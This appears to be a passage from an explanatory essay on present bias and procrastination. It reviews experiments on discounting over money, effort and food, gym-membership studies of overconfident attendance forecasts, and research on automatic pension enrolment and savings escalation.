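Using money as the reward is a more basic problem, because the model is about when people enjoy things, not when they are paid. Suppose Ana can borrow at 5% a year, and a researcher offers her $100 today or $110 in a month. However impatient she is, she should take the $110, and borrow if she wants to spend something tonight. If she takes the $100, she can still leave it in the bank. Ericson and Laibson cite a study in which only about half the participants cashed their cheques within two weeks, though all had accepted a smaller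 sum to avoid a two-week wait. They also cite evidence that American households spent only 20% to 40% of a tax rebate on non-durable goods in the three months after receiving it.

People do not seem to choose between sooner and later payments by looking up interest rates. In representative samples, Danes and Germans have required a return of nearly 30% a year for waiting, which is more than almost any credit card charges. But part of that may be distrust of the experimenter, since cash in hand is safer than a promise. When several teams of economists took care to make later payments as reliable and as easy to collect as immediate ones, present bias almost disappeared on average. Choices over money are therefore a weak test of the model, whether or not they show present bias.

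### Choosing when to work

Effort is harder to store or borrow than money. In *Working Over Time* (2013, published in a journal in 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger therefore had people choose when to do tedious work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week study. One job was to transcribe rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters, and the other was to complete rows in Tetris. A single task of either kind took just under a minute.

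In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. Each task they did in week 2 spared them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3, depending on the decision. In week 2, with the first batch of work due that day, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. They then carried out one of the 20 decisions, drawn at random with a 10% chance that it came from week 1 and a 90% chance that it came from week 2. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7 regardless of how they had divided the work, so the choice affected only when they worked and how much.

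The researchers also made everyone do ten tasks of each kind every week before making any decisions. Nobody could therefore avoid logging in by moving all their work to another week, and everyone had just been reminded how dull the tasks were.

The main analysis covers 80 people. On average, they assigned 26.59 tasks to week 2 when they chose a week ahead and 24.12, about 9% fewer, when they chose on the day. This corresponds to a β of 0.888. The researchers also had participants divide cash payments between dates and estimated a β of 0.974 for those choices. When they used only the choices with three-week delays, β for money was 0.988, which they could not distinguish from 1.

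The 9% change is modest, perhaps because people who sign up for weeks of work and wait until the end for their money are unusually patient. Participants also varied widely. About 56% had a present bias for effort, while 29% leaned the other way and took on more work when the day came than they had chosen in advance. The correlation between a person's β for money and their β for effort was close to zero (−0.05), so Ana's choices about money would be little help in predicting whether she will study.

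Present bias seems to be stronger for food. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Ericson and Laibson describe, participants chose between healthy snacks, such as apples, and unhealthy ones, such as Snickers bars. When they chose a week in advance, 51% of their choices were unhealthy. When the snacks arrived, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and the figure rose to 83%. Another team gave thirsty people squirts of juice either immediately or a few minutes later, and estimated a β of 0.52.

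### How large the bias is on average

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, accepted by *Management Science*. For money, they estimate an average β of 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, which occurs when researchers are more likely to report estimates that show an effect. For other rewards, the average is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), and they found no evidence of selective reporting. Present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume, such as food.

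Earlier estimates varied more. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, found an average β of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. The figure for money rose to 0.87 when they filled in the studies that seemed to be missing from one side of the distribution. Imai and colleagues, who looked only at experiments in which people divide a budget between dates, also found modest selective reporting in favour of present bias. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, reports that the group's later results, corrected for selective reporting, show no present bias for money and a β between 0.90 and 0.99 for effort.

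A person with the average β for money, 0.938, would wait for 100 tomorrow rather than take 80 today, but a person with the average for other rewards, 0.750, would not, because the choice reverses when β falls below 0.8. The interval for non-monetary rewards includes 0.8, however, so the average person might wait for those too. The choice in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of an unpleasant job is also closer than they suggest. With the Berkeley participants' β of 0.888, eight hours of work in two weeks' time count as 7.1 hours now, just enough to make someone do the seven hours on 1 April.

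Ana has to make an effort and give up something she enjoys, so estimates based on effort alone may understate her difficulty. Many of the estimates also come from university students, and in their 2021 analysis, Cheung and colleagues found stronger present bias among adults in general than among these students.

### Could something else explain the reversals?

Uncertainty about the future, like present bias, can also make people choose differently when a reward is near. Imagine a perfectly patient person who has been promised a reward. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the promise is completely reliable, and a 50% chance that it is unreliable and has an even chance of falling through each day. A reward tomorrow then has a 75% chance of arriving, so she prefers 80 now to 100 tomorrow. But rewards in 30 and 31 days each have about a 50% chance of arriving, so she prefers 100 in 31 days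 to 80 in 30. Someone with a β of 0.75 would make the same choices.

After 30 days, the promise has lasted so long that it is almost certainly sound. The patient person therefore still waits for the 100, while the present-biased person takes the 80. An experimenter can tell them apart by asking again a month later, but not by asking about both dates in one session. Uncertainty about when a reward will arrive is harder to rule out because, as Ericson and Laibson note, it may lead people to actually reverse their choice.

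People may also be drawn to certainty. Reddinger describes an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which people made hypothetical choices between $50 and a later $55. When the money was certain, 82% preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30 weeks. When each payment had a 50% chance of being made, those figures fell to 39% and 33%. If people simply wanted money immediately, halving the odds of both payments should not have made so much difference.

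Reddinger tested this with real work. Participants divided 360 tasks, which involved counting the zeros in strings of digits, between two Wednesdays a week apart. They chose on the Monday before the first Wednesday and again on that Wednesday. Under the usual procedure, where each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect, β was 0.895, much like the Berkeley result. When participants knew that their choice would take effect, β was 0.281. That is a very strong bias, and one experiment is not enough to establish it. But real temptations are usually both immediate and certain, as when Ana picks a video and knows she will get to watch it. If Reddinger's result holds up, most experiments have understated present bias by making temptation uncertain.

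Circumstances such as hunger may also change between the plan and the act, which might explain why people switch to chocolate. Read and van Leeuwen controlled for hunger by varying the time of day. Among people who were full on both occasions, unhealthy choices still rose from 26% to 70%. Among people who were hungry both times, they rose from 78% to 92%. Hunger makes a large difference to what people choose, but people switch even when their hunger stays the same.

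It is harder to rule out that people were busier than they expected. Ordinary surprises should sometimes free up time and sometimes take it away, so on average they would not make people postpone work. But Ericson and Laibson point out that people may be unable to change today's plans to fit in an extra hour of work, though they could make room for it next week. Augenblick and colleagues checked whether people had run out of time, and found that on average they made their choices about eight hours before the login deadline.

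Their best evidence comes from an offer they made in week 4. Participants could raise the chance that their early decisions would count from 10% to 90%. Someone worried about a busy week should refuse, to stay flexible. Yet when the offer was free, 59% accepted, and these people had shown stronger present bias in the first weeks (a β of 0.835, against 0.965 for the rest). Hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents for it, so they did not want it badly, but it is hard to see why busyness alone would produce this pattern.

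Some of the inconsistency may come from false expectations, though. Someone who always expects next week to be easier will keep putting work off even if she gives the present no special weight. The economist Matthew Gibson distinguished present bias from this kind of optimism by looking at how people respond to information about their own past choices. His experiment ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency, and the results were consistent with optimism.

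Another possibility is that people misperceive time. If each further day of delay feels shorter than the one before, a person can discount at a constant rate in felt time and still appear to discount hyperbolically when a researcher measures the delay in calendar days. For example, if a delay of D days feels like the natural logarithm of 1 + D, constant discounting at a rate of 1 gives a weight of 1/(1 + D), which is Ainslie's curve with k at 1. This explanation is close to Socrates' view that near pleasures look larger than they are. Ericson and Laibson compare the misperception to an optical illusion, and argue that someone who discovered it would try to correct her judgement rather than restrict her later choices. If they are right, misperception does not easily explain why the most present-biased participants at Berkeley accepted the offer.

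The cost of resisting temptation explains it better. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that people care about which options are available as well as which one they choose. In their model each option has an ordinary value, u, and a tempting pull, v. The value of a set of options is

the highest u + v in the set − the highest v in the set

Suppose studying has a value of 10 and no pull for Ana, while videos have a value of 6 and a pull of 3. With both available, studying scores 10 and videos score 9, so she studies. But resisting the videos lowers the evening's value by 3, to 7. It would be 10 if the videos were out of reach. If the videos have a pull of 5 instead, they score 11, so she watches them and the evening has a value of 6.

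In the second case, Ana would choose on Sunday to have only the Portuguese available, and on Monday she would watch videos if she could. Her preferences are consistent over time, even though her choices look just like those of someone with a present bias. She already thought on Sunday that if the videos were within reach, watching them would be better than struggling all evening to resist.

The first case shows one way to tell the two explanations apart. Ana would pay to have the videos blocked, even though she would have studied anyway, to spare herself the struggle. Someone with a present bias would pay for a block only if it changed what she did. Ericson and Laibson think both forces probably affect people, but how much each contributes is still an open question.

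## Misjudging one's future self: the evidence from gyms

If Ana is present-biased but sure on Sunday that she will study on Monday, she will think it a waste of money to pay to have the videos blocked, however strong her bias turns out to be at eight o'clock. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore distinguish how biased people are from how well they foresee it, since two people with the same β can differ in how they expect to act. A naive person does not foresee her bias at all and believes she will act in the future as she now wants to. A sophisticated person knows exactly how biased she will be.

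Hardly anyone is likely to fit either description perfectly. People who book themselves into alcohol clinics must expect trouble with their later choices, since a naive person would see no need for a clinic. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking, predicting each time that they will have the willpower tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, allow for people in between by adding a second number, β̂ (beta-hat), the β that a person expects to have in the future. A sophisticated person's β̂ equals her β, and a naive person's β̂ is 1. A partly naive person's β̂ lies between her β and 1, so she knows she is biased but underestimates how much.

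Suppose Ana has also joined a gym. A session takes 6 units of effort at the time and brings 8 units of better health later, and her β is 0.5. Exercising today is worth (0.5 × 8) − 6, or −2, so she skips it. Exercising tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6), or +1, so she wants to go then. If she is naive, she believes she will. But the next day she makes the same calculation, so she keeps putting off exercise while always meaning to start tomorrow.

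A sophisticated Ana knows that tomorrow's session will also seem worth −2 when the time comes. Knowing this doesn't get her to the gym, because going today is still worth −2. But she won't pay for a membership she expects not to use, and she would give up almost 1 unit today for an arrangement that made her go tomorrow. A partly naive Ana expects to go tomorrow if 8β̂ is more than 6, or equivalently if β̂ is above 0.75. With a β̂ of 0.8, she knows she is biased but still wrongly expects to go, just as a completely naive Ana would.

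### When a small bias does great harm

A β of 0.5 is a strong bias, but O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a very weak one can do significant harm. They also show that whether the bias hurts naive or sophisticated people more depends on which comes first, the burden or the reward.

In their example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order. Without present bias, she would work on the first Saturday and miss the worst film. With a β of 0.5, she counts future films at half their value, so she works as soon as that day's film seems worth less than the one she expects to miss if she waits.

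| Saturday | Cost of working today | What waiting seems to cost a naive person | What waiting seems to cost a sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (she expects to work on Saturday 2) | 2.5 (she will work on Saturday 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (she expects to work on Saturday 3) | 6.5 (she would end up working on Saturday 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | She has to work | She has to work |

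The naive person puts off the report three times and misses the best film. The sophisticated person puts it off once, then writes it on the second Saturday because she realises that she would put it off again on the third.

Foresight is less useful when the reward comes first. Suppose instead that she has a voucher for one of the four films. If she is naive, she plans to save it for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday and sees the one worth 8. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in then, so on the second Saturday waiting is worth only half of 8 to her, and she would take the film worth 5. She foresees this too, so she uses the voucher on the first Saturday, for a film worth 3.

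A much weaker bias can have the same effects if there are enough occasions to give in. Suppose β is 0.9 and a chore becomes 10% more unpleasant every day. Doing it tomorrow seems only 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99, times as unpleasant as doing it today, so a naive person puts it off. She does this every day, and if the deadline is 20 days away, the chore is 6.7 times as unpleasant by the time she does it. A sophisticated person correctly predicts when she would do it, and will not accept a delay that makes it more than about 11% worse. If a treat gets 10% better every day instead, the naive person waits until the day before the last, when it is 6.1 times as good as on the first day, rather than the 6.7 times it would reach on the last. The sophisticated person expects to give in on every later day, so she takes the treat at once.

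O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking these results too literally. A little uncertainty about her later behaviour might keep a sophisticated person from giving in so early, and a naive person might learn from experience that she procrastinates. But they doubt that learning solves the problem, since people can know that they are always too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

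Naive people may also start things they never finish. Suppose a job takes 12 hours, spread over two days, and nobody can work more than 8 hours in a day. A naive person gives today's work more weight than tomorrow's, so she plans to do 4 hours today and 8 tomorrow. She does the first 4, but that leaves the longest possible day for the second stage, and people are most likely to put off the most unpleasant stage. She may never finish, in which case her 4 hours were wasted. Joining a gym is similar, because signing up is much easier than going.

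### Three health clubs in New England

If people overestimate how much they will exercise, they should pay for more gym visits than they make. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) provides the best-known evidence. It followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs for about three years. Staff swiped each member's card while the member exercised, so the attendance records are unusually reliable.

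The two larger clubs offered three ways to pay. A monthly contract cost $70 to $85, and the club renewed it automatically until the member cancelled in person or in writing. An annual contract cost as much as ten monthly payments and expired after a year unless the member renewed it. People could also pay $12 for a single visit or $100 for a ten-visit pass. A monthly contract at $85 was therefore cheaper than the pass only for someone who went at least nine times a month, or about twice a week.

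Employers subsidised many of the memberships, so the main result comes from the 866 monthly members who paid the full price or close to it. In their first six months they paid an average of $75.26 a month for 4.36 visits, or $17.27 a visit. Four out of five would have saved money by using ten-visit passes for the same visits. Monthly members who joined early in the study lost an average of $614 of the $1,423 they spent over their whole membership.

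Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost the member $187. For a fifth of them, the gap was at least four months. These figures probably understate the delay, because someone who last went on 10 March and whose contract ended on 30 April counts as having waited one month. DellaVigna and Malmendier included only people who had paid no joining fee, so these members were not keeping their contracts to avoid paying a fee again if they rejoined.

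After the first year, members on monthly contracts were 17% more likely than annual members to still belong, even though they paid more per month for the freedom to leave at any time. Annual members went about 10% more often in the early months, so keenness doesn't explain the difference. If a member does nothing, the monthly contract continues and the annual one ends. Annual members who rarely went did drop out, and those who stayed for a second year went 5.98 times a month, compared with 4.36 for the whole group in its first year. On average, the annual members who joined early in the study spent almost exactly what they would have spent on passes.

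DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall how often they expected to go the following month. The average answer was 9.50 visits, while members of the New England clubs averaged 4.17. A monthly contract is a sensible purchase for someone who goes 9.50 times a month. When they asked the same 48 people to suppose that they would go only five times a month, 30 preferred the ten-visit pass.

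The survey is the weakest part of the study, because it was small and compared one group's forecasts with another group's visits. Still, it suggests that an economist who saw only which contracts people bought, and assumed that buyers knew how often they would go, would wrongly conclude that monthly members exercise at least twice a week.

### Other reasons to overpay

DellaVigna and Malmendier consider nine explanations, some of which do not involve any mistake. People might choose a flat fee because they dislike variable bills, but with sums this small, the dislike would have to be extreme. They might want to avoid the bother of buying passes, but that means filling in a short form every ten visits, and those few minutes would have to feel as bad as losing more than $70. Or they might enjoy being members because it makes them feel virtuous or impresses their friends. An annual contract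 shows more commitment, so it should then appeal to them even more, yet annual members were less likely to stay.

People may join when they are unusually enthusiastic and then lose interest. This would explain why attendance falls and why they are slow to cancel, but not why they overpay from the start or why the two contracts turn out so differently. Forgetting could also explain slow cancellation, although people who know they are forgetful should avoid contracts that renew automatically, and about nine in ten members chose one. Forgetting does keep some people away from the gym. *A systematic review of interventions to increase attendance at health and fitness* describes a trial with 2,463 new members of a Swedish gym, in which email reminders over three months raised visits by 13%, a worthwhile gain but far too small to turn four visits a month into nine.

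Sales pressure is harder to dismiss, because clubs earn more from people who seldom go if those people pay a flat fee. DellaVigna and Malmendier looked at 1,566 monthly members whose health insurer had told them they could either pay $6 a visit or get 20% off a flat-fee contract. Their flat fees still worked out to $10.31 a visit, so they didn't choose the contract because they were unaware of the alternative. Staff may have talked them into it, and DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that persuasion could explain some of their findings. But it would not explain why people in a shopping mall expect to go to the gym so often.

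A sophisticated person could also choose the flat fee deliberately, because having no charge at the door makes it easier to go. This would explain the $17.27, but not the slow cancellations. Suppose leaving takes $15 worth of trouble and saves $1 a day, and β is 0.7. To a naive person, cancelling today costs $15, while cancelling tomorrow seems to cost 0.7 × (15 + 1), or $11.20, so she waits until an unusually easy day comes along. A sophisticated person knows she would keep waiting, so she cancels sooner. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that sophisticated people would take about 5 days on average to cancel with a β of 0.8, and less than 15 days even with a β of 0.5. Naive people with a β of 0.7 would take more than 60 days on average, and about a fifth would take over four months, which is what the clubs' records show. The match is impressive, but it depends on the trouble of cancelling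 being much the same from day to day.

The remaining explanation is some kind of overconfidence. People may overestimate their future self-control, or they may overestimate their efficiency, which is how reliably they will get round to tasks such as exercising and cancelling contracts. Either mistake would make them buy too much and cancel too late. DellaVigna and Malmendier also found that members who paid more per visit tended to take longer to cancel, as one would expect if a single trait caused both. But the correlation was only about 0.19, so most of the variation must have other causes.

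### Comparing people's forecasts with their own visits

Later studies asked people for forecasts and then tracked the same people. In *Can financial incentives help people trying to establish new habits?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) did this at a gym in a large Midwestern city. They put a survey and an offer into the enrolment packs of 836 new members, and 690 took part. The participants had just paid to join, and on average they planned to go three times a week.

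Some of them had good reason to doubt the plan, since 55% said in the same survey that they had never tried to keep up an exercise routine, had never succeeded, or had been unable to keep one going for long. Members of the control group, who received a $30 gift card however often they came, still put their chance of making at least nine visits in the first six weeks at 78% on average, but only 48% did so. They averaged 9.4 visits over the six weeks, when three a week would have come to 18. They went about twice in the first week and about once a week by the end of the second month. The gym's records don't include exercise people did elsewhere, but the forecasts were about visits to that gym.

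The other participants could earn a prize for making nine visits in those six weeks. The prize was a $30 gift card, a $60 gift card, or an item worth about $30 that they chose when they joined. The researchers hoped that people who had picked out an item, such as a blender, would already think of it as theirs and work to avoid losing it. The prizes raised the share who reached nine visits by 9 or 10 percentage points, but added only about 0.14 visits a week, an increase that could easily be due to chance. They had no detectable effect after they ended.

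The $60 card seems to have had mixed effects. More people in that group than in the control group made just over nine visits, but more also made very few, perhaps because some gave up once the target seemed out of reach. Carrera and colleagues suspect that overconfidence weakened the effect of all the prizes. Someone already sure of making nine visits has no reason to change her plans for a reward she expects to get anyway. In line with this, people who could win a prize rated their chances of making nine visits no higher than the control group did. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the prizes may also have had little effect because they were modest and arrived only after six weeks.

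People who say they will go to the gym three times a week may just be describing their hopes. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (2015), Acland and Levy used choices involving money to measure people's forecasts. They studied 111 students and staff at Berkeley who did not exercise regularly, and offered them choices between various sums of cash and coupons that would pay between $1 and $7 for each day they visited the gym in a particular later week. Someone who values a $3 coupon at $6 presumably expects to go about twice. The researchers also asked people how often they would go if they had the coupon.

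The two methods gave similar predictions, both much too high. Before the main part of the experiment, people predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they went on to make, and a month later they still predicted 2 to 4 times as many. Neither steady discounting nor a fully foreseen present bias can explain this, because in both cases people's predictions should be right on average. Acland and Levy conclude that people are at least partly naive.

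During the month between the two sets of forecasts, half the participants could earn $100 by going to the gym twice a week. Acland and Levy report that these people made 0.188 more visits a week than the others in the two months after the payments ended, and that the difference faded after the winter break. They interpreted this as a short-lived habit that people had failed to foresee because of projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present ones. A later *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* shows that the result rests on misreported estimates, and that the correct ones do not confirm that a habit formed. If no habit formed, the participants were right not to predict one. The criticism does not address how far people overestimated their visits.

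### Measuring bias and awareness together

Gym studies show that people's forecasts are wrong, but not how much of the error comes from present bias. To find out, researchers need to measure a person's β and β̂ in the same task. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in a three-day online experiment, reported in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*.

The work was to copy out strings of characters. For each day, participants chose how many jobs they would do at each of five rates of pay, from 1 to 9 pence a job. Each job was longer than the one before, so three jobs meant copying 6 strings and thirteen meant copying 91. Participants made these choices both in advance and on the day itself, and predicted what they would choose later. A computer then picked one of the choices for them to carry out. They could earn 20 pence for a nearly correct prediction.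 The researchers kept this sum small so that people would not work harder just to make their predictions come true.

All payments arrived on the third day. People who chose work on the first day would therefore be paid two days later, while those who chose on the third day would be paid that evening. This allowed Cerrone and colleagues to estimate present bias for effort and for money separately. Earlier experiments of this kind had to assume that the two were the same. When Cerrone and colleagues made that assumption with their own data, people seemed more aware of their bias than they were.

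Participants took on 4.17 more tasks, or about 14%, when the work was for a later day than when it was for the same day. They predicted a difference of 3.09, so they foresaw about three quarters of the change in their own behaviour. The estimates of β for effort range from 0.70 to 0.79, and those of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88, so the average participant was partly naive. For money, participants showed little or no present bias on average. Roughly three quarters of participants correctly anticipated the direction of their bias for both effort and money, even if they misjudged its size.

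These people misjudged their workload by only about one task in thirty, while Carrera and colleagues' new gym members planned about twice as many visits as they made. One reason for the difference may be that a gym visit is all or nothing. Someone who is a little more reluctant to copy out strings than she expected copies slightly fewer, but someone who is a little more reluctant to exercise may not go at all. Suppose Ana's true β is 0.72 and she expects it to be 0.84, both within Cerrone and colleagues' estimates. She thinks that tomorrow's session will be worth (0.84 × 8) − 6, or +0.72, when the time comes. It will actually be worth −0.24, so she will skip it. The same will happen with every session she plans, even though she anticipates more than half of her bias.

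Participants may also have found their behaviour in the experiment unusually easy to predict, since they had practised the task and were looking only a day or two ahead. A new gym member has to imagine several weeks of evenings, including rainy ones.

### What gym data cannot show

Gym members are probably more optimistic about their attendance than people in general, because those who know they would never go have little reason to join. DellaVigna and Malmendier's clubs also kept no attendance records for people who paid by the visit, who may have been the best at predicting how often they would go. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because Acland and Levy recruited people who did not exercise regularly, without telling them that the study was about exercise, and these participants also overestimated their visits. However, the participants all came from one university.

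A high price per visit doesn't prove that someone made a mistake, either. Most members would have saved money on passes if they had gone just as often, but some might have gone less. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.8 faces the same costs and benefits as Ana. A session is worth +0.4 to her when it is free at the door, and −0.6 if the entrance fee feels like one more unit of immediate cost. She goes only if she has paid in advance, and may think $17 a visit is a fair price for going at all. In the shopping mall, 18 of the 48 people still chose the $70 contract when they were told to expect five visits a month, which would have cost $50 on a pass. Acland and Levy's participants, however, did not seem to want an extra incentive to go. People who wanted one should have valued the coupons at more than they expected to earn from them, but on average the participants valued them at slightly less.

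Finally, someone who always expects next week to be easier will buy too large a membership even if nothing tempts her to stay at home. Acland and Levy's participants lowered their forecasts over the month whether or not they could earn the $100. They made their first forecasts near the start of the semester, and the researchers suggest that they may not yet have realised how busy they would be. Attendance records can't show whether people misjudged their schedules or their susceptibility to temptation. Cerrone and colleagues come closer to isolating temptation, because they compare work for today with work for another day. But their participants were copying out strings for a few pence, which is very different from buying a year's gym membership.

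## Savings and study plans that are not carried out

A gym member has to make an effort several times a week, but an employee who wants to save more for retirement usually only has to fill in a form. Her employer then takes the money from her pay every month until she fills in another form to stop it. So if people put this off too, repeated effort can't be the whole reason plans fail. Employers also keep exact records of what each person saves, so researchers can check whether people do what they say they will.

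### A survey checked against payroll records

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, made this check at an American food company with about 10,000 employees. The company offered a 401(k), a pension account into which employees pay part of their salary before tax. In January 2001 they sent a survey about saving to 590 employees with internet access at work, and 195 gave usable answers. On average, these respondents thought they should ideally save 13.9% of their income.

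Of every 100 people who answered the survey, 68 said they were saving too little. They seem to have been right, since records show they were paying an average of 5.8% of their income into the plan, compared with 9.0% for those who thought they were saving about the right amount. Of the 68, 24 intended to raise their contributions in the next few months, most of them within two months. Four months after the survey, only 3 of the 24 had done so.

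Those 3 in every 100 were only six or seven people, so the exact proportion is uncertain. But even if the true number were three times as high, most of the plans would still not have been carried out. A more serious problem, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge, is that we don't know what people meant by their answers. Some may have said they saved too little in the way that people say they ought to read more, without having decided to do anything about it. Others may have meant to raise their contributions eventually and given the survey an optimistic date.

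After a series of financial seminars at an insurance company, the same researchers compared what the employees who attended planned to do with records of what they did. Many planned to change how they saved, but very few did. They had given up time to learn about their pensions, so they are less likely to have stated these plans only to be polite.

### Making inertia work for saving

If people tend to leave things as they are, an employer may get more of them into its pension plan by enrolling them automatically. Under automatic enrolment, the firm pays part of each new employee's salary, usually 3% to 6%, into the plan unless the employee opts out. Choi and colleagues studied three large companies that introduced it in the late 1990s. After six months, 26% to 43% of employees who had to sign up themselves were in the plan, compared with 86% to 96% of those enrolled automatically. After three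 years the difference had narrowed to between 31 and 34 percentage points, because about two thirds of those who had to sign up had done so.

Employees also tend to keep whatever contribution rate the firm picks for them. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that raised its default rate from 3% of pay to 6%. Among employees who had been in the job for 15 to 24 months, the share contributing 3% fell from 28% under the old default to 4% under the new one, while the share contributing 6% rose from 24% to 49%. A low default can therefore do harm, since some of the people who stay at 3% would have chosen a higher rate if they had had to choose for themselves.

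A default of 3% is also far below the 13.9% that employees at the food company thought ideal. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan called Save More Tomorrow to raise contributions gradually. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension until their contributions reach a ceiling, and they can leave the plan at any time. Asking for agreement in advance suits people with a present bias. Take-home pay doesn't fall, and people who do nothing after joining will go on saving more.

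In 2004, Thaler and Benartzi reported that at the first company to try the plan, 78% of the employees who were offered it joined, and 80% of those who joined stayed in through their fourth pay rise. Their average contribution rose from 3.5% of pay to 13.6% in 40 months, even though they had earlier turned down an adviser's suggestion to save more straight away. However, Thaler and Benartzi had no randomly chosen comparison group, so they could not tell how much these people would have raised their contributions anyway.

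Other firms later made such increases the default for new employees, a policy known as automatic escalation. Benartzi and his co-authors found that about 25% of employees sign up for escalation when they have to ask for it, and estimated that about 85% accept it when it is the default.

### What remains after people change jobs

Most studies of automatic saving looked at employees who stayed with one firm, and often only at their first year or two there. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed people for up to five years and took account of what happened when they left. At nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, escalation or both, they compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant share of pay that would have produced the same savings by the end of the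 job if investments grew by 5% a year.

Four of the firms introduced automatic enrolment on its own. Beshears and colleagues report that the estimated gain at these firms shrinks with each factor added to the calculation.

| What the calculation takes into account | Gain from automatic enrolment, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year only | 2.2% |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8% |
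| Employer contributions that people lose by leaving early | 1.5% |
| Money that people withdraw when they leave | 0.6% |

The first reduction occurs because people who have to sign up gradually do so, and then raise their contributions faster than people whom the firm enrolled. The second occurs because many employers add money to an employee's pension but take it back if the employee leaves within a few years. This matters a great deal when turnover is high, and at these nine firms between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years.

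Withdrawals make the largest difference. When people left their jobs, they took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash instead of keeping it in a pension. Some did not choose to, because an employer could close an account of less than $1,000 and send the person a cheque. The remaining gain of 0.6% of salary is $300 a year for someone earning $50,000.

Escalation had an even smaller effect, raising saving by 0.2% of pay at the two firms that added it to existing automatic enrolment (0.3% in an earlier version of the paper). Among a larger group of 21 pension plans, only 43% of employees accepted their first automatic increase, 36% the second and 29% the third, far below the 85% in the earlier research. Most of the accepted increases would have happened without the policy, because people raise their contributions on their own as they settle into a job.

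Two firms are a small sample, and acceptance is higher elsewhere. At firms whose plans are run by Vanguard, a large investment company, about 60% of employees accept escalation. When Choi and colleagues assumed a similar rate, and that none of the additional increases would have happened otherwise, the estimated gain from escalation rose to 0.9% of pay. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even this generous estimate is far below the ten percentage points that Thaler and Benartzi's savers gained.

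Someone who cashes in a pension may be failing to carry out a plan, which present bias would make more likely, or may have just lost a job and need the money for rent. Others may not be able to afford the extra saving in the first place. When Britain made automatic enrolment compulsory, each month of enrolment at small firms added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so people were in effect borrowing about a fifth of what they saved. However, they defaulted on loans slightly less often, so they did not seem to be getting into trouble. In a review of research on workplace pensions, the economist Jonathan Reuter also concludes that the effects on saving are smaller in the long run than in the short run, and that debt pays for some of the saving.

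### When putting it off does little harm

People who start saving late may not lose much if they catch up by themselves. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2019) found that catching up took about three years. By then, the median worker who had to sign up had contributed as much to the pension in total as the median worker enrolled by the firm. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Choukhmane (2025) uses records from more than 100 American pension plans and a representative British survey, and confirms that the average gain from automatic enrolment is modest after three years, although it makes saving considerably more equal.

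Automatic enrolment does not seem to create a habit of saving. In Britain, Choukhmane compared people who had just moved to firms where workers had to sign up themselves to join the pension. Those whose previous employer had been required to enrol its workers were about 13 percentage points less likely to join than their new colleagues, and their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay.

Choukhmane also modeled saving over a whole working life, assuming that changing one's contribution has a fixed cost, in time and mental effort as well as money. Economists had previously estimated that this cost would have to be thousands of dollars to explain why people fail to join. Suppose an employer will add $1,000 a year to an employee's pension if she contributes. If she loses that money for good by not joining, only a large cost of joining can explain her choice. But if she can contribute more later,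 she recovers part of the benefit, and if she might soon change jobs, she might have to give back her employer's money anyway. Choukhmane found that, with these possibilities included, a cost of about $250 was enough to explain people's behavior without any present bias.

In this model, a new employee may have good reason to wait, such as paying off a credit card or expecting to earn much more in a few years. Automatic enrolment in the model makes almost no difference to most people's wealth in retirement, though it helps the lowest earners, for whom $250 is a larger share of income.

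This is a good argument against treating everyone outside a pension plan as weak-willed, but it does not fully excuse the employees at the food company. They said they were saving too little and would change this within months, not in three years, but most of them did not. Their plans failed, even if this cost them little in the end. And $250 is a lot for a short form, so that figure needs explaining too.

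### Hassle and delay

Employers have separated some of the possible causes by changing how people join savings plans. One large firm used to require every new employee to state by a deadline how much they wanted to contribute, even if the answer was nothing. When the firm dropped the deadline and let people sign up whenever they liked, new employees' participation after three months was 28 percentage points lower. They took two and a half years to reach the rate that earlier employees had reached in three months. Beshears and colleagues take this to mean that most people think they should save but procrastinate.

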